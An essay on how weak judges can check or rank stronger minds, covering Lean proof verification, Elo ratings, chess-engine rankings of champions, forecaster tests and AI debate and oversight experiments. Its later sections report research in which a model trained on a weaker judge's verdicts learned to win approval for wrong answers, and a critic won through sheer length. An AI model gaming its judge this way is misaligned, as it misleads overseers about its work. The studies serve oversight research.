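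The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because the proof checker Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true of most people, who will never run the check or study how Lean works. But trusting Lean differs from trusting a grandmaster's word about a chess position, because any sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and can use a checker written by someone else.

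Human reviewers also miss errors. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal version, which its staff and dozens of AI agents had completed in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions. But Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also reports 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy.

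The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's team proved it in a different way. Lean's kernel could not have found any part of the classification, but it requires a proof to spell out every step, even those that expert readers take for granted.

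### Does the formal statement mean what was meant?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they had in mind. Buzzard gives the example of the statement that no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

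That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a proof only a few lines long.

The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal version by Loeffler and Stoll, which they had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge couldn't have worded the statement to suit the proof. The classification is harder to judge, because about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its formal statement means. Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

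Buzzard considers Axiom's success in proving the statement the strongest evidence that it is right. This is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition left one of the 26 groups off the list, the statement would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if a definition were so loose that it covered every finite simple group, the statement would be true and almost worthless, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

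A formal proof may also have little to do with the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that another of the company's formal proofs, about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the written argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds despite such a mismatch, but readers can't rely on the written version to explain why it is true.

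### What a checked answer leaves open

A correct answer isn't always evidence of ability. Someone who shows you that 8051 is 83 times 97 may have started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them. To test whether they can factor numbers, you have to choose the number yourself. The Riemann hypothesis meets this condition in practice, because mathematicians have been trying to prove it for more than 160 years and there is no known proof to copy.

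Even then, the result shows ability only at that task. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her as finding the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. The system proved a result that experts had failed to prove, but it couldn't explain the proof clearly to one of them. No program can reliably check the clarity of an explanation the way Lean can check a proof.

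Much valued work, like that explanation, has no proof checker. This includes economic policies, philosophical arguments and advice to a friend. The lack of a checker also affects what AI systems learn, because companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use where a program can check for success. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a report in MIT Technology Review on new tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. Models were improving exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers but were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

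Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The METR results fit this, and the way companies train their models plausibly explains it. But performance on open-ended tasks is harder to measure. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they were probably right about the designs they rejected, but if a model had produced one whose merits they couldn't recognise, they might have rejected that too. A solution to a verifiable task can get full marks even if nobody understands it.

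People can make some work checkable by stating exactly what they want. A programmer might require that a file compressor always restores the original file, then ask an AI system to prove that it does. As Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now*, in theory only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is correct. The hard part is then writing the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof will matter more as arguments become increasingly superhuman, because having experts read them informally won't be enough. But it also argues that people probably can't leave machines to decide what to prove, because knowing what a human wants "may be inseparable from being one". One sentence covers most of what users want from a compressor, but nobody has written a comparable sentence for a good economic policy, and economists would probably disagree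 about what it should contain.

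## Can a weak judge tell which of two stronger minds is better?

A government has to choose between its economic advisers even though no proof checker can verify their policies. It only has to judge which adviser is more likely to be right. This is easier than checking their work, and a judge who couldn't do either adviser's job can sometimes manage it.

### Match results

Chess players settle the matter by playing. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed, turns results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the points is

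$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings should score 50% each, and a player with a 400-point lead should score 10/11, or about 91%. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them.

The formula uses only results, so it can rank chess engines even when no human can judge which one's moves are better. If one engine scores 550 points out of 1,000 against another, a spectator who understands none of the moves can use the formula to estimate that it is about 35 rating points stronger. Two equally strong engines would produce a lead that large in fewer than one in 500 such matches.

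Ratings also let us compare players who have never met. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* notes that the designers of early chess machines had few chances to challenge top humans, so they needed to forecast their machines' skill on the human scale. If A should score 91% against B, and B 91% against C, then A's rating is 800 points above C's and A should score 99% against C. This assumes that strength lies on a single scale. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, as in the cycles described earlier, no set of ratings could predict all three matches.

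Adding 100 points to everybody's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating is meaningful only relative to others in the same pool. This makes it hard to compare players from different eras. According to one historical rating scheme, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world chess champion, had a rating in 1876 about as high as those of recent champions, but he earned it against players who were much weaker than today's.

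### A weaker program ranks the champions

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko tried to compare champions of different eras by the quality of their moves. Their judge was Crafty, a chess program rated at about 2620. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, so if human and computer ratings are comparable, he should have scored nearly 80% against it. Guid and Bratko chose Crafty because they needed a program whose code they could modify (*Computers choose*, 2006).

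Guid and Bratko took 1,397 games from world championship matches, containing over 37,000 positions, and skipped the first 11 moves of each game because modern players know far more about openings. In each position Crafty searched 12 plies ahead, or six moves by each side, and further where pieces were still being exchanged. It gave a value in pawns to the champion's move and to the best move it found. A champion's score was the average difference between these two values. They left out moves in positions that were already clearly won or lost, because a player who is winning may sensibly prefer a safe move to the best one.

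Crafty put the 14 champions in an order that began and ended like this:

| Champion | Average loss per move, in pawns | Complexity of positions faced |
|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 |
| *eight others* | | |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.355 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 |

The last column measures how often, and by how much, Crafty changed its choice of move as it looked further ahead. José Raúl Capablanca, who was champion in the 1920s, had the simplest positions of the 14 champions, which gave him fewer chances to go wrong. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first, Capablanca second and Steinitz still last.

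They also checked Crafty's evaluations against game results, which didn't depend on Crafty. For each game, they compared the result with the difference between the two players' average errors. The correlation was 0.89, so the player with the lower average error by Crafty's measure usually did better. This is good evidence that Crafty could identify the mistakes that decide games, but weaker evidence that it could separate two champions who rarely made such mistakes.

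### Why a weak referee can get the order right

Many readers objected that a program rated 2620 couldn't judge players stronger than itself. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested this by repeating the analysis with Crafty, the judge, searching to each depth from two to 12 plies. A program plays much worse when it searches less deeply, so if the ranking depended on the judge's strength, it should have changed.

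Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, reports that Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz came in that order at almost every search depth. Guid and his colleagues also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions for each player and ranked the players at each depth. Capablanca came first in 95% of these rankings. However, only 48 of the 91 pairs of champions had scores that differed by more than chance could easily explain, so the data didn't show who was better in the other 43.

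Guid and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which every position has one best move and ten inferior ones. Player A finds the best move 90% of the time, B 80%, and C and the referee 70%. A player gets credit for a move if it matches the referee's choice, so the formula for the grader without an answer key applies, with ten wrong answers in place of four. The referee credits A with the best move in 0.9 × 0.7 + (0.1 × 0.3)/10, or 63.3%, of positions, B in 56.6% and C in 49.9%. These figures are lower than the players' true rates, but they rank the players correctly, and C gets no advantage from being exactly as good as the referee.

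The players stay in the right order as long as the referee is more accurate than random choice, which with 11 moves means an accuracy above 9.1%. But a poor referee shrinks the differences between players, so the judge needs more positions to detect them. The last column below shows how many positions from each player the judge would need for the gap between A and B to reach twice its standard error.

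| Referee's accuracy | Credit for A | Credit for B | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 100 |
| 70% | 63.3% | 56.6% | about 430 |
| 20% | 18.8% | 17.6% | about 8,300 |

A weak judge can therefore make up for a lack of skill with a lot of evidence. The weakest referee might learn almost nothing from a single game between A and B, but a career's worth of games could be enough to identify the better player.

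### Does the method reward playing like Crafty?

The model assumes that the players' mistakes are unrelated to the referee's. Shared mistakes can reverse the ranking. Suppose C copies the referee's choice in 30% of positions and plays independently in the rest. C's true accuracy is still 70%, because the referee's choices are also right 70% of the time. But the referee now credits C with 64.9%, more than A, so C ranks first despite being the weakest player.

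The computer scientist Søren Riis raised a similar objection on the chess site ChessBase. In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), he argued that Guid and Bratko had only found out which champion played most like Crafty, and that letting Crafty judge the champions was "like having a tone-deaf judge who was the greatest composer". Crafty would come first on its own list by definition, with an average loss of zero. Riis thought that stronger programs would behave less like Crafty, so Crafty would tend to rank all the engines rated above 2700 in reverse order.

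Riis gave examples of winning moves that Crafty misjudged. In a game against Nigel Short in 2001, Kasparov moved a bishop to h6, a crushing move that may have been the only one that won. Crafty penalised it by more than two pawns and didn't rank it among its 20 best moves. Crafty also penalised Bobby Fischer 0.41 pawns for a rook sacrifice that, according to Riis, was the only clear way to win. Riis found no examples in which Crafty completely misjudged a move by Capablanca.

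A few striking examples can't show how often such errors occur or whether they change the ranking, but they suggest that Crafty's errors weren't spread evenly. If it missed deep attacking moves more often than quiet ones, it would have undervalued attacking players however many positions it analysed. More evidence reduces random errors, but it leaves a bias in place while making the judge more confident in the result.

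Guid and Bratko had already run one test relevant to the objection. They used Crafty to judge five strong engines in matches against leading humans. The engines lost between 0.062 and 0.090 pawns per move, less than any of the champions, and Guid and Bratko took this as a sign that Crafty could recognise stronger play. The engines might have matched Crafty's moves simply because they were engines too, so the test doesn't refute Riis. With only four to eight games each, it also couldn't show whether Crafty would rank the engines correctly.

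Replacing the judge was a better test. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes repeating the analysis with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of its time. Capablanca and Kramnik again ranked highest, and Euwe and Steinitz lowest. But Kasparov overtook Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than before. Guid and Bratko concluded that a program's style can affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

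A program that valued positions quite differently from Crafty reproduced much of the ranking, which suggests that the ranking measured more than resemblance to Crafty. The two programs could still share a bias. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that a quiet player is likely to score better on this kind of measure than one who deliberately seeks difficult positions, and calls for a justification of Crafty's apparent ability to rank stronger players. Capablanca's first place is therefore less secure than Steinitz's last place, which stayed the same with the other program and after the adjustment for complexity.

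Riis also doubted that even a perfect judge could rank all moves. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a fallible opponent, the best move is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, so the quality of play in a drawn position depends on who the opponent is.

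A later study by Jean-Marc Alliot used a much more powerful judge, a strong engine running on 640 processors, to analyse over two million positions from the champions' games (Friedel, 2017, *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*). Its results predict, for example, that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43. In CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*, Alliot asks whether the best player is one who is generally better but sometimes makes serious mistakes, or one who never finds quite the best move but avoids disasters. A stronger engine doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how much weight one gives to each kind of error.

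### Testing one forecaster

Most subjects have neither matches nor chess engines, but many forecasts come true or fail in public. A farmer can therefore record a forecaster's predictions and check whether she is calibrated, as in the earlier example. This test helps a novice identify an expert when the forecaster is honest, but a charlatan who knows how the test works can pass it.

In a place where it rains on half of the days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the farmer nothing new. This charlatan's forecasts have a squared error of 0.25, while those of the farmer's good forecaster averaged 0.16, so the farmer could fail anyone who scores above 0.2. But if the chance of rain really is 50% every day, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of that chance would also say 50%, score 0.25 and fail. To guarantee that true experts pass whatever the weather is like,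 the farmer has to let the charlatan pass too.

Economists have proved that this problem is very general. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can always produce calibrated forecasts by choosing them partly at random, according to Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019). In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this result from calibration to any test that true experts are sure, or nearly sure, to pass. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) extended it to tests with no fixed end date.

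The proof treats the test as a game between the charlatan and an opponent who chooses the weather, perhaps by rolling dice, and wants him to fail. If the charlatan knew which dice the opponent was using, he could work out the true chance of rain each day and pass by forecasting like an expert. He therefore has a good reply to every way of choosing the weather at random. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that there is then a single way of choosing forecasts at random that does about as well against all of them, and he can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

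The theorems concern charlatans who choose their forecasts in order to pass, and finding the right mixture of forecasts may be very hard. Other ignorant forecasters can still fail, as someone who predicts a 90% chance of rain every day in a desert soon will. The theorems also assume that the tester requires the test to pass true experts in every possible situation and sees only the forecasts for days that actually arrive.

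Relaxing either demand can help. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that true experts are likely to pass and that charlatans can't defeat by randomising. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, explains that such strong results are possible if the expert has to state in advance the probability of every possible sequence of future events, which real forecasters rarely do.

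Stewart's solution lets a few true experts fail. The tester makes her own forecasts alongside the expert's, and he passes only if his forecasts eventually fit the facts better than hers and continue to differ enough from hers. Given the tester's beliefs about how the world might work, a charlatan is certain to fail. A true expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without his help, in which case she has little need of him. The test therefore comes close to recognising an expert by whether he is "better than me", and the tester can apply it without understanding how he makes his forecasts.

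### Comparing two forecasters

A second expert can serve the same purpose as the tester's own forecasts. In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proved that a simple test can always identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the true probabilities beforehand. Kavaler and Smorodinsky add that the test may fail to distinguish the experts if the uninformed one's forecasts are close to the informed one's.

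The farmer couldn't tell whether a forecaster's squared error of 0.25 came from ignorance or unpredictable weather. Comparing two forecasters solves this problem because both face the same weather. If a rival scores 0.16 on the same days, the farmer knows the weather was predictable enough for a forecaster to do better than 0.25.

The test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecaster gave to everything that happened divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day. Ines knows this and says 70%, while Otto says 50%. A wet day multiplies the odds in Ines's favour by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. A dry day multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If seven days out of ten are wet, the odds in her favour after those ten days are

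$$1.4^7 \times 0.6^3 \approx 2.3$$

to 1. To find out how long it takes to reach 100 to 1, we can add logarithms instead of multiplying. The average gain per day is

$$0.7\ln(1.4) + 0.3\ln(0.6) \approx 0.0823$$

and ln(100) is about 4.605, so it takes about 4.605/0.0823, or 56 days on average. Luck still matters, and after 56 days there is about a 5% chance that the odds will favour Otto.

Otto can't escape by choosing his forecasts more cleverly. Suppose he gives rain a probability of *q*. A wet day, which has a 70% chance, multiplies the odds in his favour by *q*/0.7, and a dry day multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/0.3. On average, the odds change by a factor of

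$$0.7 \times \frac{q}{0.7} + 0.3 \times \frac{1-q}{0.3} = q + (1-q) = 1$$

whatever *q* is, so Otto can't expect to improve his odds. It follows that if they start even, the chance that they will ever reach 100 to 1 in his favour is at most 1 in 100. A charlatan facing a test alone needs only to find forecasts that the test can't reject. Otto has to fit the facts better than someone who knows the true probabilities, and no strategy makes that likely.

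He can delay the verdict by making forecasts closer to hers.

| Otto says | Days for the odds to reach 100 to 1 in Ines's favour, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56 |
| 60% | about 210 |
| 65% | about 820 |

The farmer loses less from the delay than the table suggests, because when the two forecasts are similar, he loses less by listening to Otto. But Otto mustn't see Ines's forecasts before making his own. Otherwise he could copy them, and the odds would never change.

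Some comparisons can't be settled, however long the tester waits. If Ines and Otto disagree only on the first day and make identical forecasts from then on, the odds will stay at 1.4 or 0.6. In *On comparison of experts* (2017), Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved that in cases like this, a test that never picks the wrong expert must sometimes leave the comparison undecided.

### When neither forecaster is informed

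Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the two experts knows the true probabilities. If neither does, the likelihood ratio can still strongly favour one expert, but this shows only that one fits the facts much better than the other, not that either is good. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin that decides whether it rains. One forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. Both are wrong, but the test favours the first because 60% is closer to the true 50%. The odds in favour of the first forecaster would reach 100 to 1 after only nine or ten days on average.

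The winner may not be the more useful forecaster. Suppose one forecaster always says either 0% or 100% and is right on 99 days out of 100, while a second says 50% every day. On the day the first forecaster is wrong, she has given zero probability to what happened, so her likelihood ratio against the second forecaster falls to zero and stays there. Yet her average squared error is only 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the second, and the farmer would do much better to follow her advice about his hay. Like the overconfident forecaster earlier, though, she would be dangerous to rely on if a single mistake could ruin him.

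A chess win shows which player was stronger but not how strong either player is, since two beginners can produce a winner as easily as two grandmasters. Similarly, a judge who wants to know whether the better of two minds is good enough to rely on needs a third point of comparison, such as a mind of known ability or the judge's own forecasts.

### How a novice chooses between experts

Daily rain gives the farmer hundreds of results. A patient whose two doctors disagree about an operation has to decide once, and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered such cases in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and described five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

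| Evidence | What the novice can do | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See which of them answers the other's objections | The better debater may be wrong |
| Agreement by other experts | Count how many take each side | Some may just be repeating what others said |
| Appraisals by people who assess experts | Look at degrees, prizes and professional certificates | The assessors may be no better than the experts |
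| Interests and biases | Look for an expert who gains from one answer | Both experts may have something to gain, or the whole field may share a bias |
| Track records | Compare past answers with what happened | The novice may not be able to tell which answers were right |

Like Crafty's ranking, the evidence from several experts agreeing depends on independence. Suppose each expert is right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, and the novice starts with no view. One expert's opinion puts the odds on that answer at 7 to 3. If two more experts reach the same answer independently, the odds rise to (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. If those two would have repeated whatever the first one said, the odds stay at 7 to 3. Goldman makes this point about a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds nothing because they would have agreed with anything he said, true or false. The novice therefore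 needs to know how the experts came to agree as well as how many there are.

Evidence about an expert's interests, such as a surgeon's fee for operating, mostly bears on honesty rather than ability. Relying on assessors, such as those who award medical degrees, raises Socrates' problem again, because somebody has to judge whether the assessors know any medicine.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers even if they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a claim can be out of a novice's reach at one time and obvious at another. Only someone who knows astronomy can work out that an eclipse will occur over a certain town on a certain date a century from now, but anyone standing in the town that day can see whether the prediction was right. A novice who has watched many such predictions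 come true has good reason to trust the same astronomer about an eclipse that hasn't happened yet.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) that some fields offer novices no test like the eclipse. Car repair does offer one, since an owner who knows nothing about engines can still tell whether the mechanic has got the car to start. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no such test and no connection with another field that has one. Connections matter because a novice can use the other field's test. For example, a novice can't check a theorem about how metals bend, but can see whether the bridges that engineers build with its help stay up. Moral judgement and the appreciation of art are plausible examples of islands, since novices have no comparable way to tell which of two moralists or critics is right.

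On an island, choosing an expert requires some of the expertise that the novice lacks. Nguyen thinks novices there still have some resources for finding a good expert, but can easily fall into a trap. Someone with slightly poor taste in music may choose a critic who shares it. Following the critic's advice makes her taste worse, which leads her to choose an even worse critic next time. Each step looks like progress to her because every new critic confirms what the last one taught her.

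Goldman's other kinds of evidence are much weaker on an island. If the leading critics trained their successors and also award the prizes, agreement and credentials may only show who belongs to the same school. A good record in another field, such as forecasting rain, doesn't help much either, because moral judgement may require a different ability.

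## How well do people and models judge AI work they could not have done?

The listener with poor taste may never find out that her critics are misleading her, because no test outside music would expose the mistake. Researchers who study weak judges avoid this problem by choosing questions they know the answers to and hiding those answers from the judge. They can then count how often the judge accepts a wrong answer from a more capable model. Such errors matter because companies train AI models partly on judges' verdicts, and the models may come to know more than the judges. Researchers call the difficulty of supervising such models the problem of scalable oversight.

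### Debates about an unread story

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped the honest side would usually win, because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and two copies of a model that had the story argued over them for three rounds. A program checked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. That answer was wrong half the time.

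| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who had the text answered about 89% of such questions correctly, so the debate was almost as good as reading the story. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and picking the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate when they heard a debate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when they heard from an adviser.

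These judges lacked a text, but Khan and colleagues describe them as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. A reader can understand a quotation from a chapter they missed, but someone who can't follow a proof may gain nothing from hearing its key line.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model. Across nine tasks, debate always beat the single adviser. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, and its advantage on the others was small or absent.

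The single adviser was a weak comparison for debate because it had to defend a wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether it chose correctly or not. In debates where one side could choose its answer, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The tasks were programming problems, which can be marked by running tests, and visual puzzles with a known solution. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, accepted or rejected the answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The comparison condition had no critic.

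| Strong model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 98% | 7 to 14 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 31% | none |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | 53% | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 91% | 14 points |
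| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 100% | 16 points |

The gain is the improvement in a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the first two rows, the strong model leads its judge by about nine points, but only the first judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. The two judges that gained nothing mostly summarised what the critic had said. The whole benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing.

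This is plausible, but five pairs of models can't establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough.

### People as judges

Most of these experiments used weak models as stand-ins for people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran similar experiments with 507 people and a range of models. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and each judge chose between a true and a false statement. About half the people started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

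Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but its final score is only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each group, a nine-point gap between the final scores would arise by chance about one time in five. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

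Other results from the same study make the benefit more believable. When Carro and colleagues added people who had read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% of the larger sample had the right answer after the debate. Among the quarter or so who were most confident, 75% did. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

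The model judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Different starting points partly explain the contrast with people, because a judge who is already right 85% of the time has little to gain from hearing a good case for the wrong answer. But the contrast remains when the starting points are similar. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they started at about 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, while the other three models they tested from leading companies barely changed. Experiments with model judges are therefore an unreliable guide to how people would do.

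### Learning to fool the judge

A judge who is usually right can still fail badly if a model trains on its verdicts, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google model was trained to solve competition mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker model that acted as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. As training went on, it approved more solutions, but fewer of them were right.

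The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, and showed the judge its objections. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

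The critic had to keep its objections to 150 words. In early trials without this limit, it won nearly every time by writing at length, because the judge took length as a sign of a good argument. Earlier research cited by Kenton and colleagues found that training on human approval can likewise make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Voters who preferred the older model

People sometimes judge an AI system's work without a debate, an answer key or knowledge of which system produced it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company, posted five pairs of answers on social media, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from GPT-4. According to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, Karpathy asked people to vote for the better answer and promised to reveal eight hours later which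 model had written each one.

Investing.com's article *GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-4.5 won only the first of five votes, with 56%, for a piece in which the two models made fun of each other. It got 43% for a stand-up routine about OpenAI and 35% or 36% for each of the other three pieces, which included a poem in the voice of a retired search engine. Karpathy was surprised, because he thought GPT-4.5 was better in subtle ways such as tone.

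On three of the questions, nearly two-thirds of voters chose the same answer. They would have split about evenly if they couldn't tell the answers apart, so they must have noticed some difference, whether or not they understood what made an answer good. They may have missed a subtlety that Karpathy saw, or seen it and preferred a plainer joke. We can't tell which from the votes, because a poem has no ground truth. It would help to know whether experienced readers of poetry, judging independently, agreed with Karpathy.

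A third possibility is that there was little improvement to recognise. A reader commenting on *On GPT-4.5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was struck most by how similar the paired answers were, and thought both were bad in much the same way. There were also only five questions, so even if each model had an even chance of winning each vote, the newer one would lose at least four about 19% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the company's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of queries. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but Karpathy's questions were all requests for creative writing, so they couldn't reveal an advantage at anything else. The voters may have reached what Yegge calls their demand horizon.

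Public websites called arenas collect many more such votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It examines whether votes correlate with an answer's length, formatting (such as bold type and lists), vocabulary and sentence structure, and finds that many of these associations overlap. It also describes an earlier study of another arena, LMArena, in which correcting for length and formatting changed the ranking. That study couldn't determine whether these features had misled voters or were real signs of quality.

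A longer answer can win because voters mistake length for thoroughness, or because it contains a step that the shorter one left out. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, supports the second explanation. Models scored higher when they were allowed to write longer briefs, because they covered more of the points on the marking list. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a judge for length can make it worse. On a set of summaries that people had scored for quality, the correction reduced the judge's success at picking the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. But the judge was measured against people's scores, and people may also like length for its own sake.

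### Models that favour their own mistakes

Companies increasingly use models to mark other models' work because human experts are slow and expensive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

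Goel and colleagues suspected that judges favour any model that makes the same mistakes as they do, and not only their own relatives. To test this they needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reflect accuracy, because two very accurate models will usually agree. They built theirs on a simpler one,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between unrelated mistakes and identical ones. Goel and colleagues' version also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

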